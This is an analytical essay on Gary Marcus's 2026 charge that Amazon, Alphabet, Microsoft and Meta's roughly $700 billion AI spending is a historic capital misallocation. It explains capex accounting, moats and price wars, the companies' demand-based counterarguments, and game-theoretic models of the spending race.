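# Gary Marcus's claim that Big Tech's AI spending is the greatest capital misallocation in history

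## What Marcus said in April 2026 and what it means

In late April 2026 Gary Marcus, an American AI researcher, called the largest technology companies' spending on AI the greatest misallocation of capital in history. He meant the roughly $700 billion that Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) planned to spend that year. Most of it would go on data centres, buildings full of computers where the companies train AI systems and run them for customers. Companies that do this on the largest scale are known as hyperscalers.

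On 29 April, all four hyperscalers reported their January–March earnings, and three of them raised their spending plans. Marcus responded in a post on X. Moneywise's *NYU professor Gary Marcus says Silicon Valley’s AI spending* quotes two phrases from it, "sheer insanity" and "greatest capital misallocation in history". The next day, the financial news site MarketWatch quoted him giving four reasons: the companies were making no major profits on AI, none of them had a technical moat (a lasting advantage that rivals cannot copy), a price war was inevitable, and few of their customers were seeing major returns.

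On 30 April Marcus put the phrase as a question in the title of a newsletter post, *The greatest capital misallocation in history?*, but in the post itself he called the spending crazy. He took MarketWatch's attention as a sign that scepticism was rising, and added that it should be. He had held this view for a long time and still held it in November, when he dated his first financial warning to August 2023 in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026).

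Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University who founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought. In her interview with him, *Not on the Best Path*, Leah Hoffmann introduces him as one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. His main target is the large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer and act. More than a year before the post on X, Marcus (2025) complained in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that about half a trillion dollars had gone into a premise he thought unlikely to succeed.

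### The spending plans

Amazon kept its capital spending plan at about $200 billion, unchanged since February. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's capital spending was $128 billion in 2025, and that its shares fell 11% in after-hours trading when it first announced the $200 billion plan. Microsoft (2026) told analysts to expect roughly $190 billion over the calendar year. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Anat Ashkenazi raised the company's range from $175–185 billion to $180–190 billion. Meta (2026) raised its range from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion.

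The four plans total $695 billion to $725 billion. In *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year*, the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2026) gives combined totals of about $410 billion for 2025 and just over $200 billion for 2024. According to the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), shares in Alphabet and Amazon rose that week, Microsoft's were flat and Meta's fell 10%. Evans points out that Meta, unlike the other three, has no cloud business that rents computing capacity to other firms.

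Some of the increase would buy no extra computing. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion to higher component prices, and Meta gave them as the main reason for its own raise. Alphabet added $5 billion to each end of its range to cover investment that came with Intersect, an energy and data-centre developer it had just acquired. Microsoft's plan had risen the most. Before these raises, Wolf Richter's *AMZN, GOOG, MSFT, META, ORCL Plan $700 Billion in Largely AI-Related Capex* put the company at $145–150 billion, and its total reached $700 billion only by including a fifth firm, Oracle.

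Marcus was also judging spending that mostly hadn't happened yet. Moneywise puts the four companies' first-quarter total at $130.6 billion, less than a fifth of the $700 billion planned for the year. To reach $700 billion, they would have to spend about $190 billion in each of the remaining three quarters.

The $700 billion is the companies' entire capital expenditure, although headlines often describe it all as AI spending. Amazon's share, $200 billion, includes warehouses and other logistics for its shops, and Fortune also lists robots, semiconductors and satellites. Amazon does not publish the split, but Evans reports that the company says its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), will account for the vast majority. Shelf Awareness' *Amazon's First Quarter* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, also reports that most of the first quarter's $43.2 billion went to AWS and generative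 AI. Alphabet spent the overwhelming majority of its capital expenditure that quarter on technical infrastructure, with about 60% of the infrastructure spending going on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment. But Alphabet charges part of the cost of that infrastructure to the division that holds Google Search and YouTube, and whether a new server that answers search queries counts as AI spending is partly a matter of judgement.

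The companies also count capital expenditure differently. When Microsoft takes on a finance lease, a long lease that works much like a purchase, it books the full value in the quarter when the lease begins. Meta counts the payments on such leases as it makes them. Capital expenditure also leaves out some AI costs, such as AI staff, which both Microsoft and Alphabet named among the reasons for their rising operating expenses. So although the $700 billion is a fair guide to the size of the building programme, it only roughly measures the cost of AI.

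### The terms in the accounts

The dispute depends on a few financial terms. Suppose a company buys an AI server for $300,000. That price is roughly realistic, since Goldman reports that one of Nvidia's AI chips can cost up to $40,000 and a server with eight of them hundreds of thousands. The rest of the example is invented. The purchase price is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money a company spends on assets that last more than a year. The electricity the server uses is an operating cost.

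If the company expects the server to last five years, it subtracts $60,000 from its profits each year rather than the full $300,000 at once. This yearly charge, called depreciation, depends heavily on how long the asset is expected to last. About two thirds of Microsoft's $31.9 billion of capex in the quarter went on short-lived assets, chiefly processors, and the rest on assets that it expects to use for 15 years or more. Spread over 15 years, the long-lived third adds about $0.7 billion a year to depreciation. The other two thirds would add over $4 billion a year if the chips last five years, and more if they wear out or become outdated sooner.

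If the company rents the server out for $135,000 a year and spends $60,000 a year running it, its annual profit is $15,000 after depreciation and $12,000 after tax at 20%. But in the first year, $72,000 comes in from operations and $300,000 goes out for the server, so free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) is minus $228,000. In each of the next four years, free cash flow is plus $72,000 if the company buys nothing more.

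The same gap appears in the real accounts. In the first quarter Meta's operations brought in $32.2 billion and its capex was $19.8 billion, so its free cash flow was $12.4 billion. Its charge for depreciation and amortization (the equivalent for intangible assets) was only $6.0 billion. Most of what Meta spent on equipment that quarter had therefore not yet reduced its reported profit, but will over the following years. Calculated the same way, Microsoft's free cash flow for the quarter was $15.8 billion and Alphabet's was $10.1 billion. Amazon reported $148.5 billion of cash from operations over the twelve months to March but just $1.2 billion of free cash flow, because it invested nearly all the cash the business brought in. Thin free cash flow alone is not evidence of waste, since a company in the middle of building something very profitable would have it too.

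Whether the server was a good purchase depends on the cost of capital, which is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. If the company borrowed a third of the $300,000 at 6% and raised the rest from shareholders who want 12%, its cost of capital is 10% (ignoring the tax relief on interest). The $12,000 profit is a return on invested capital of only 4%. To recover their $300,000 over five years, with a 10% return on whatever is still outstanding, the investors need about $79,000 in cash a year, but the server generates $72,000. They would have done better to put the money elsewhere, even though the server makes an accounting profit every year.

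The last term, moat, means the lasting advantages that protect a company's profits from its rivals. Fortune (2025) credits the investor Warren Buffett with popularizing the word. Suppose a competitor buys an identical server and offers it at $115,000 a year. If the first company's customers can switch freely, it has to match that price, leaving $55,000 after running costs, which is less than the depreciation. If their software works only on the first company's machines, the company has a moat and can keep charging $135,000. Without a moat, it makes a loss each year but will still rent the server out, because it has already spent the $300,000 and $55,000 is better than nothing. A price war can therefore continue long after anyone would want to buy another server.

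### Three meanings of misallocation

Capital misallocation is investment that yields less than the same resources would have yielded in another available use. The definition doesn't specify whose yield counts, or whether to judge the investment by its outcome or by what the investor could have known beforehand. Marcus's phrase can therefore mean that investors earn less than their cost of capital, that society would have gained more from another use of the money, or that the decision was unreasonable given what the companies knew. People easily confuse these claims, which should be judged separately.

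The server rented out at $115,000 a year loses money for its owner, but it can still benefit society. If a hospital uses it to help read scans and saves $160,000 a year in staff time, the server produces $100,000 of value a year after running costs of $60,000. That is well above the $79,000 that the same capital would have had to earn elsewhere. Society as a whole gains because the hospital gains more than the investors lose. A server can also be profitable but waste resources. An owner with a moat might charge $180,000 a year to a firm that uses the server to write fake product reviews. The owner would clear $108,000 a year after tax, but the electricity, chips and engineers' time would have done more good almost anywhere else.

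Whether the decision was reasonable is also a separate question. Suppose that before buying, the company had good grounds to expect a 70% chance of renting the server at $180,000 and a 30% chance of having to accept $115,000. Its expected cash is 0.7 × $108,000 + 0.3 × $55,000, or about $92,000 a year, well above the $79,000 it needs. Buying is the right decision, even though three times in ten it will end in a loss that looks foolish afterwards. Another company might buy the same server without checking whether anyone wanted it, and still make money by luck.

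Marcus's statement covers all three meanings without separating them. His claims about profits, moats and price wars concern the investors in the four companies. His claim that few customers see major returns bears more on society, though it also threatens the investors, since customers who gain little will eventually stop paying. "Sheer insanity" is a judgment of the decision. Evidence for one meaning isn't automatically evidence for the others. The price war is the clearest example, because customers keep the money that the companies lose by cutting prices. If Marcus is right that a price war is coming, the builders are more likely to lose money, but that doesn't show that society will.

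The evidence on these two questions also becomes available at different times. Whether the companies decided unreasonably depends on what they could know in April 2026. Nobody could know by then whether their investors would lose money, because the companies had not yet bought most of the equipment and the returns depend on years of rents and prices.

Calling the spending the greatest misallocation in history also means ranking it against others, and the ranking should be by money lost, not money spent. A $700 billion programme that recovers 90% of its cost loses $70 billion, which is less than a $100 billion project loses if it recovers nothing.

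## Marcus's case against the spending

The $700 billion would rank among history's worst losses only if most of it were never recovered. Marcus expects that mainly because of competition. He made the argument in *Why things will eventually fall apart* in early June 2026, after Google announced that it would sell shares to raise money. AI companies, he argued, behave as though one of them will win nearly the whole market, as Google did in web search with over 90%. But they are all building essentially the same technology from essentially the same data, so none has a moat that would let it take 90% of the market. With no clear winner, nobody can charge monopoly prices, and price wars follow. He concluded that the companies will all have paid too much for the modest profits such a market allows.

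The argument is stronger when combined with what Marcus writes elsewhere about costs, which stay high while prices fall. A company has to keep paying to develop new models because rivals soon match each one. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic spent $10 billion developing a single family of models, Claude 5.5. If rivals caught up after six months, Anthropic would have to earn nearly $1.7 billion a month above running costs during its lead to recover that sum. Running the models is expensive too, since every answer uses electricity and time on costly chips.

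He also thinks unreliability limits what customers will pay. An LLM produces likely text rather than looking up facts, so it sometimes fluently states falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour and costs $60. If an AI does it in a minute but someone needs 40 minutes to check the result, the customer saves about $20 and won't pay more than that, however few competitors the AI company has. In February 2025 Marcus called competition and unreliability a "double whammy" and predicted that many AI companies would probably never make back their investments.

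### From missing revenue to missing moats

Marcus's first objection, in August 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, was about revenue. In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, he wrote that valuations assumed trillion-dollar markets, while the industry's actual revenue was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. He expected programmers to remain customers because they are trained to catch a model's mistakes, but thought other paying customers might soon become discouraged. Eleven days later, in *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?*, he cited an S&P Global survey in which only 28% of respondents had an AI project running at enterprise scale.

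In November 2026 Marcus recalled that his next article after the "dud" post had already made the point about moats. The point isn't in either article, but he was making it by late November 2023, when he pointed out that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had reproduced much of OpenAI's work within a few months. He argued that OpenAI's real value was its people, not its data or intellectual property. By March 2024, in *It’s been a big year, GPT-4! Ten birthday observations*, he expected price wars.

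His criticism of another project that spring comes closest to the charge he made in 2026. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion project called Stargate for 2028–2030. In *The Second Worst $100B Investment in The History of AI?*, Marcus judged only driverless cars a worse investment, since they had by then absorbed over $100 billion and returned little. He argued that a $100 billion LLM would still be an LLM and would stumble in unexpected situations, as driverless cars had. It might do only slightly better than a $1 billion model on many tasks while costing much more to run, and most customers wouldn't pay the difference. It would need some unique ability that customers would pay very high fees for.

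Marcus suspected that the planners were counting on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as resourceful as people in every domain, and on customers paying any price for it. He doubted both assumptions. He also warned that the project would draw talent away from other approaches and so delay AGI. Unlike his points about prices and profits, this warning concerns a loss to society, since the same people could have done more useful work.

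In July 2024 Meta gave away a model that performed about as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, on many tests. Marcus contrasted OpenAI with the young Facebook, which could afford years of losses because no competitor could match its social network. OpenAI's customers could switch at almost any time, and he saw only a familiar brand to keep them. By that November he had connected these points in a passage, quoted by the website Mind Matters, that goes from similar models to a lack of lasting competitive advantages, price wars, the cost of chips and elusive profits. In October 2026 he added another cost in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?* (Marcus, 2026), naming legal liability for the actions of poorly controlled AI agents as a major new issue.

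Marcus's 2023 complaint about revenue is much weaker now. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *‘It’s almost tragic’* that Marcus himself put the sector's revenue at roughly $25 billion a year in August 2025. That is at least 25 times his figure from two years earlier. The companies have found customers, so his case now depends on whether they can serve those customers at a profit.

### The airline comparison

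Marcus made the argument in the Financial Times on 25 June 2026. He wrote that LLMs were unlikely to give anyone the near-monopolies that protect today's technology giants, and that airlines were a better analogy. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) quotes the four things Marcus thinks hold airlines back: small margins, intense competition, high expenses and dependence on hardware from outside vendors.

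Airlines have small margins for much the same reason that a server owner without a moat loses money. Once a flight is scheduled, one more passenger adds little to the cost, so the airline would rather sell the last seats cheaply than leave them empty. If its rivals do the same, fares may cover the fuel and the crew but not the plane. A company with idle chips has the same incentive to cut the price of its model.

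Competition is intense because the products are so alike. Two airlines that fly the same aircraft between the same cities differ mostly in fare and timetable, and Marcus thinks rival LLMs are roughly the same product. Both industries also have heavy costs that they can't easily avoid. Airlines have to pay for planes, fuel and crews, and model makers have to pay for training and data centres. Airlines buy most of their large jets from Boeing or Airbus, and most model makers depend on Nvidia's chips. Suppliers with so few competitors can keep much of the profit.

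The comparison fits the hyperscalers less well. The headline of Ma's article applies it to them, but Marcus's own words are about LLMs. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent computers to other companies, including model makers, so part of their business is more like leasing planes to airlines. If a price war makes people use AI more, their rental income could hold up while the model makers struggle. Alphabet and Meta also use AI in advertising businesses that already make a lot of money, and Alphabet and Amazon design some of their own chips.

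Size helps a model maker more than it helps an airline. An airline needs roughly twice as many planes to carry twice as many passengers, while a model maker that doubles its customers needs more chips to serve them but doesn't have to train the model again. The largest model makers therefore have lower average costs, which could eventually leave only a few of them in the market.

On the other hand, AI hardware is a worse asset than an aircraft. An airliner can fly for more than 20 years, and other airlines will buy it second-hand. Marcus argues in the same article that most chips lose value as better ones appear, and that more efficient models needing far fewer expensive chips could replace LLMs.

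Marcus (2026) acknowledged on X in June that falling AI prices are good for consumers, but said they make it even harder for hyperscalers to profit. Cheap flights have similarly been good for passengers, even if they hurt shareholders.

### The AI he would rather fund

Marcus ends the Financial Times article by allowing that some form of AI might well be worth the money going into data centres if it were reliable, efficient and compatible with human safety. He calls betting on the present version "premature".

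Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. For example, a neural network could read a taxpayer's rambling letter and pick out the writer's income and number of children, and an ordinary program could then apply the tax rules and calculate the bill. The network might misread the letter, but the program can't invent a tax rule, and an inspector can check each of its steps. In the passage from November 2024, Marcus argues that hallucinations have no principled solution in systems that work only with the statistics of language, and that such systems need explicit facts and tools for reasoning about them. In the summer of 2026, he suggested in *China catches up* that America should perhaps stop racing to sell the cheapest LLMs, since it was unlikely to win, and develop new forms of AI better suited to science and medicine.

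The line between LLMs and the alternative is less clear than it used to be. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus argued that the advance was Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, and that it isn't a pure LLM. Leaked source code showed a 3,167-line component that matches patterns using explicit instructions, as classical symbolic AI does. A month later, Marcus (2026) said the AI companies' use of such tools vindicated what he had argued for 30 years.

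If so, the companies he accuses of betting on the wrong kind of AI are already selling an early version of the right kind. Claude Code still relies on an LLM, which runs in the same sort of data centre, so at least some of the new buildings and chips will serve the hybrid systems he wants. Agents don't necessarily need less computing, either. Ma reports that Microsoft is moving one of its agents, Copilot Cowork, to usage-based pricing because customers who give it hundreds of tasks a week can run up very high costs. This makes "premature" harder to defend. But it doesn't give any company a lasting advantage, since competitors can copy rules written in ordinary code, especially after a leak.

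Research on neurosymbolic AI also probably could not have used $700 billion in a year. Marcus's alternative is therefore largely to wait, funding research now and building on this scale only once a method justifies it. Whether waiting would have been better depends on how much the present systems are worth in the meantime.

### Predictions, concessions and interests

In his writing of June 2026, Marcus predicted that no company would dominate LLMs as Google dominates search, that the companies would find they had overpaid, and that small investors and retirement funds would probably suffer as AI companies sold shares to the public. He gave no dates and admitted that the timing was hard to predict. In August, Marcus (2026), in *Two ways it might all fall apart*, still expected a collapse "sooner or later", which might be sudden or a slow fizzle. These predictions add little to the reasoning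 behind them, because a forecast with no deadline is almost impossible to prove wrong.

Marcus has tended to be early when suggesting when a correction would come. In August 2023 he thought the field, at its valuations then, could come to "a fairly swift end", and that OpenAI could struggle to justify its $29 billion valuation. In February 2025 he expected a major correction, possibly soon, and the next month he published *GenAI’s day of reckoning may have come*. That August he told Lichtenberg, "We are off the cliff." But investors had valued OpenAI at more than $150 billion in late 2024, and by December 2025 its valuation was $500 billion, according to *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* (2025).

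At the start of 2025, Marcus defended his forecasts about the technology and its economics in *Review of past predictions*, but wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". In November 2026, when he believed the bubble was finally bursting, he conceded that inflated valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He also acknowledges that Anthropic had one profitable quarter, though he attributes it to a craze for heavy use and to subsidies from Musk.

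Marcus attributes the delay to investor psychology. He thinks the economics never made sense and the open question was when investors would notice. He told Lichtenberg that he thinks every day of the saying, usually credited to the economist John Maynard Keynes, that markets can stay irrational longer than an investor can stay solvent. That explanation may be right, but it would fit a delay of any length. It also leaves out how much the product and its sales changed in those years, which gave investors some reason to pay more. Still, share prices reflect what investors expect, so Marcus could be wrong about valuations for years and right that the data centres will never pay for themselves.

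Marcus has a personal stake in the dispute. He has founded two AI companies and worked at other AI start-ups, and he has spent decades promoting the approach that he says the industry neglects. If LLMs disappoint, his reputation benefits, and rival methods might get more funding. He also sells subscriptions to the newsletter in which he makes much of his case. These are reasons to check his facts and his choice of examples, but they don't affect whether his conclusion follows from his premises.

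### Which steps the conclusion needs

Some steps in Marcus's argument could be wrong without weakening it much. For example, the companies may not expect one winner to take everything. That expectation would explain why they are spending so much, so it matters to his charge of insanity, but a price war would cut their returns whatever their motives.

Marcus's conclusion could rest on either the claim that models are unreliable or the claim that AI companies lack moats, provided that claim is strong enough alone. Perfectly reliable models would still be cheap if a dozen companies sold equivalent ones, and even a monopolist would struggle to sell a model that nobody trusted. If one company built a reliable model that no rival could match, his case would fail for at least that company.

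Marcus moves too quickly from the absence of a monopoly to price wars. A few large firms can share a market profitably if none is keen to undercut the others. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all make money from cloud computing, though none has close to 90% of the market. Marcus's best answer is that there are open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Even if the large firms don't undercut each other, they can't stop an outsider from offering such a model cheaply, and he says Chinese ones have already forced price wars.

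Price cuts don't settle the matter either, because profit also depends on running costs and sales volume. Model makers usually charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Suppose a company charges $3 per million tokens, spends $1 on running the model, and needs $10 billion a year to cover its training, buildings and chips. It breaks even at 5 quadrillion tokens a year. If a price war halves the price to $1.50 and the running cost stays at $1, it needs to sell four times as many. If the running cost also halves, it needs only twice as many, and more efficient software might let the same chips handle the increase. Marcus's argument therefore requires prices to fall faster than running costs, and by more than growth in use can make up for.

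Marcus also has to show that the model makers' problems extend to the hyperscalers. He closes his early June article by citing the economist Brad DeLong, who sees no plausible way for Anthropic or OpenAI to earn the lasting high margins their valuations imply. But DeLong counts the hyperscalers among the competitors squeezing those two companies, so what hurts Anthropic may not hurt a hyperscaler such as Amazon.

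In November, Marcus (2026) argued in *Game over, man?* that nobody can keep selling chips forever to companies that make no profit from them. The same applies to renting out data centres, as long as model makers are the main tenants. But if hospitals, banks and shops run cheap open-weight models on rented machines, they could keep paying the hyperscalers long after the companies that trained those models have stopped making money.

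## The companies' case for building now

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, agrees with Marcus that no single AI model will dominate. On Amazon's July 2026 earnings call, according to a transcript published by VectorShift, he said AWS could be very successful without a leading model of its own. He expects customers to use many models, all of which they can run on Amazon's machines, so his case depends on continued demand for those machines.

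The companies have largely kept to their plans since April. At the end of October, the blogger Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put their combined total for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Amazon's plan had risen to $220 billion and Alphabet's to $195–205 billion, while Microsoft's had fallen from about $190 billion to $170 billion. Fitzgerald attributes the last $5 billion of Microsoft's cut to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027.

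### More demand than capacity

Jassy argued in his April letter to Amazon's shareholders that AWS did not have enough capacity to meet demand. AWS had added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, expected to double its total by the end of 2027, and was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it. Two large customers had asked to buy the entire 2026 supply of computing on Graviton, Amazon's own general-purpose processor, and Amazon had refused because other customers needed it too.

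In July, Jassy said that even raising Amazon's 2026 spending to $220 billion would leave it short of capacity that year, and probably in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). The extra $20 billion was for more expensive memory chips, so the increase itself isn't a sign of stronger demand. But CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* quotes him calling the demand Amazon already had for 2028 "striking". By October, AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 6,200 a day, and Jassy said customers were "gobbling it up" almost as quickly (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

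The other cloud companies give the same reason. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the company's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, early in 2026, that the year's spending was to meet customer demand and take advantage of growing opportunities. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as telling analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply".

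The companies' sales support their executives' claims that demand is strong, though executives who are spending this much have an incentive to say so. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales grew 39.3% in the third quarter, which would be hard to achieve if many of its machines were idle.

A shortage today is still weak evidence about demand in 2030. Customers who expect a shortage may reserve more capacity than they need, or reserve it with several suppliers at once. Some of the shortage comes from the companies' own choices. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft gives chips to its own assistant, Copilot, before customers of its cloud service, Azure. That may be a good use of the chips, but Azure customers would wait less if Microsoft served them first.

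Much of the demand also comes from a few buyers. In July Jassy compared the use of AI to a barbell. At one end, AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic use enormous amounts of computing. At the other, businesses save money on tasks such as customer service and fraud detection. The middle consists of the ordinary programs that companies run every day, most of which use little AI so far. Jassy expects these to become the largest source of demand, but he said he didn't know whether their use of AI would grow as steeply as the labs' has.

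### Contracts and the order of spending

Signed contracts are better evidence of demand than a waiting list, because customers who sign have committed money. In his April letter, Jassy denied that Amazon was spending about $200 billion "on a hunch". OpenAI had recently committed to spend over $100 billion with AWS, and other customers had signed agreements that Amazon had not announced. He said customer commitments already covered a substantial portion of AWS's 2026 capex, much of which would start earning money only in 2027 and 2028. By July, customers had reserved most of the capacity planned for 2027 and some of the capacity planned for 2028.

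A contract's value, however, depends on the customer's ability to pay, and OpenAI can pay $100 billion only if its sales or investors provide the money. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reports that Microsoft's backlog, the value of contracts for services it has yet to deliver, grew 84% in a year with OpenAI included and 25% without it.

Amazon can also limit its losses by buying servers late. Jassy said in July that the company starts paying for a data centre about two years before it can put servers in it, but buys most servers only a few months before they go into use. "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital," he said. The building should last more than 30 years, so Amazon can leave it empty until customers need it. Servers have a useful life of at least five to six years, and Jassy said they pay for themselves in a little under three.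 He also said most new contracts for AI capacity run for at least five years.

At that rate, the $300,000 server in the earlier example would bring in a little over $100,000 a year after running costs, well above the $79,000 its investors needed. This comparison leaves out tax and the cost of the building, and it no longer holds if the customer stops paying in the second year.

The companies' freedom to stop spending is limited too. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's disclosure that it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, under multi-year agreements. How much Alphabet could save in a downturn depends on whether its suppliers would let it cancel or delay purchases. Tunguz thinks Microsoft has kept more freedom to slow its spending than Amazon has, because Hood describes Microsoft's spending on short-lived equipment as something she can reduce. But Jassy claims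 much the same freedom over Amazon's spending on servers.

### Why the companies won't wait

Jassy addressed the pace of building on the October call, in a passage that Fitzgerald reproduces. He said AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. He conceded that spreading the capex over 25 years might be more convenient, "but that's not the world that we live in", and added that the company could fund its plan.

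The argument depends on his claim that the opportunity won't last, because being able to fund a plan doesn't make it worthwhile. He gives two reasons in his April letter. First, AI seems to be spreading about ten times faster than electricity, which he says took 40 years to transform the economy. Second, customers want to run AI close to their other software and data, so a company that picks a cloud provider now may stay with it for a long time.

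Jassy cites AWS as a precedent. Its early growth also required heavy capital spending and reduced free cash flow, and at a planning meeting in 2014 a senior Amazon leader asked why the company was in the business at all. AWS went on to become very profitable. But it is only one case, and Jassy chose it knowing how it ended. AWS also had a long head start on its competitors then, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are now all expanding at once.

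Meta has no cloud business, so it can't cite customers waiting to rent its computers. In October it told investors that Muse, its AI system, needed a lot of computing power to run. It expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and profitable once its revenue had grown. Meta is therefore building for income it mostly doesn't have yet. The efficiency forecast also weakens the case for more chips, since the same machines could do about ten times the work. Meta would need more machines only if use grew even faster.

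### The risks of building too much and too little

When Jassy wrote that Amazon would not be "conservative", he was implicitly comparing the mistake of building too much with the mistake of building too little. A company that builds too much can pause and let demand catch up. If it has 50% more capacity than customers want and demand grows by 20% a year, the surplus will be filled in a little over two years. If demand grows by only 5% a year, that would take more than eight years, and the chips would wear out first.

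A company that builds too little has to turn customers away, and they may take the rest of their business elsewhere. For Alphabet, the danger is that people will ask a rival's AI their questions and stop seeing the ads beside Google's search results. Chittum reports that investors already worry about AI's effect on Google Search, whose revenue growth slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third.

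An invented example shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend an extra $100 billion. If it builds and demand is strong, the project earns $50 billion more than it costs, including the cost of capital. If it builds and demand is weak, it loses $60 billion. If it doesn't build and demand is strong, rivals take existing business worth $100 billion. If it doesn't build and demand is weak, it neither gains nor loses.

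Let *p* be the probability of strong demand. In billions of dollars, building is worth 50*p* − 60(1 − *p*) on average, and waiting is worth −100*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 29%. At any higher probability the company should build, even though the project may well lose money. At 40%, for instance, building loses $16 billion on average, but waiting loses $40 billion.

The break-even probability is *L* / (*L* + *G* + *C*), where *L* is the loss from building when demand disappoints, *G* is the gain from building when it arrives, and *C* is the existing business that a company loses by waiting. If *C* were zero, the company would need a 55% chance of strong demand to justify building. If it could instead halve its loss to $30 billion by leaving some buildings empty and not buying the servers, the break-even probability would fall from the original 29% to 17%.

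The weakest number is *C*. Jassy says customers want their AI near their data, and that more of their data is with AWS than anywhere else. But those customers won't leave quickly just because Amazon is a little late with new capacity. If waiting cost Amazon only $20 billion of its existing business, the break-even probability would rise to 46%.

The calculation also applies only to the next $100 billion. Once a company has enough capacity to keep its present customers, building more protects little of its existing business. Suppose that for a second $100 billion, *G* is $20 billion, *C* is $10 billion and *L* is $80 billion. The company would need a 73% chance of strong demand to justify the spending. So unequal risks can justify a large programme, but not necessarily one of $220 billion.

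### If AI soon does much of the skilled work

The case for building now is much stronger for people who expect AI to automate a large share of skilled work within a few years. Amazon and Alphabet don't rely on this expectation in public. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of superintelligence on earnings calls, found none on either company's October call.

If employers paid $5 trillion a year for skilled office work and AI did a fifth of it at half the price, they would pay $500 billion a year for AI's share, or $1 trillion if AI did two fifths. If each AI worker needs time on a chip, the supply of computing power limits how much of this work AI can do, and $700 billion of capex may be too little. Tech companies would also have to start building early, because a data centre begun in late 2026 would open around the end of 2028.

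The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects this kind of AI soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of the first milestone before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. That evidence is relevant, but it doesn't show how quickly hospitals or law firms will change the way they work.

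The Forecasting Research Institute collected much later forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. Chips bought in 2026 will have worn out by about 2032, so if those forecasts are right, the companies would have to replace them several times before AI reached that level.

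The two forecasts are closer than their dates suggest. AI could do half of all office work, and easily pay for the data centres, long before it beat the best professionals in every occupation. The institute also asked its questions in April and May, half a year before the AI Futures Project's update. And a median of 2050 allows some chance of a much earlier arrival, which may be enough to justify building now. If strong demand brought a $500 billion gain on the extra $100 billion, the break-even probability in the example would fall to about 9%, or 11% with no threat from rivals.

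But that calculation holds only if the builders keep the gain, and a price war between companies selling equally good AI workers could pass most of it to employers. A person can therefore accept the earliest dates and still agree with Marcus about the returns to investors.

### The spending race

A more serious objection is that even if every company has calculated correctly, spending that makes sense for each of them can be wasteful for all of them together. In the example, a company that waits loses $100 billion of business to rivals, whose shareholders gain what its own shareholders lose. Spending to avoid that loss prevents a transfer between the two groups of shareholders.

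Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, with the payoffs from the example and a 40% chance of strong demand. If one builds and the other waits, the builder takes all the business that the other loses, worth $40 billion on average. If both build, neither takes customers from the other. The table gives each company's average gain or loss in billions of dollars.

| | B builds | B waits |
|---|---|---|
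| A builds | A −16, B −16 | A +24, B −40 |
| A waits | A −40, B +24 | A 0, B 0 |

A does better by building whatever B does. If B builds, A loses $16 billion instead of $40 billion, and if B waits, A gains $24 billion instead of nothing. B faces the same choice, so both build and lose $16 billion each, although both would have been better off waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to wait would spare shareholders this loss, but competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict supply.

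With these payoffs, the dilemma arises when the chance of strong demand is between 29% and 55%. An investor who owns shares in both companies, as most index funds do, would want neither to build. The table leaves out customers, who might gain from the extra capacity.

The companies answer that total demand is growing, so they aren't simply fighting over the same customers. In the example, if the chance of strong demand is 70%, each company gains $17 billion on average when both build. Each would still build whatever the other did, but now the result is good for both. Since companies would also build if the chance were 40%, the fact that four well-informed companies are all building is not evidence that the investment will pay off.

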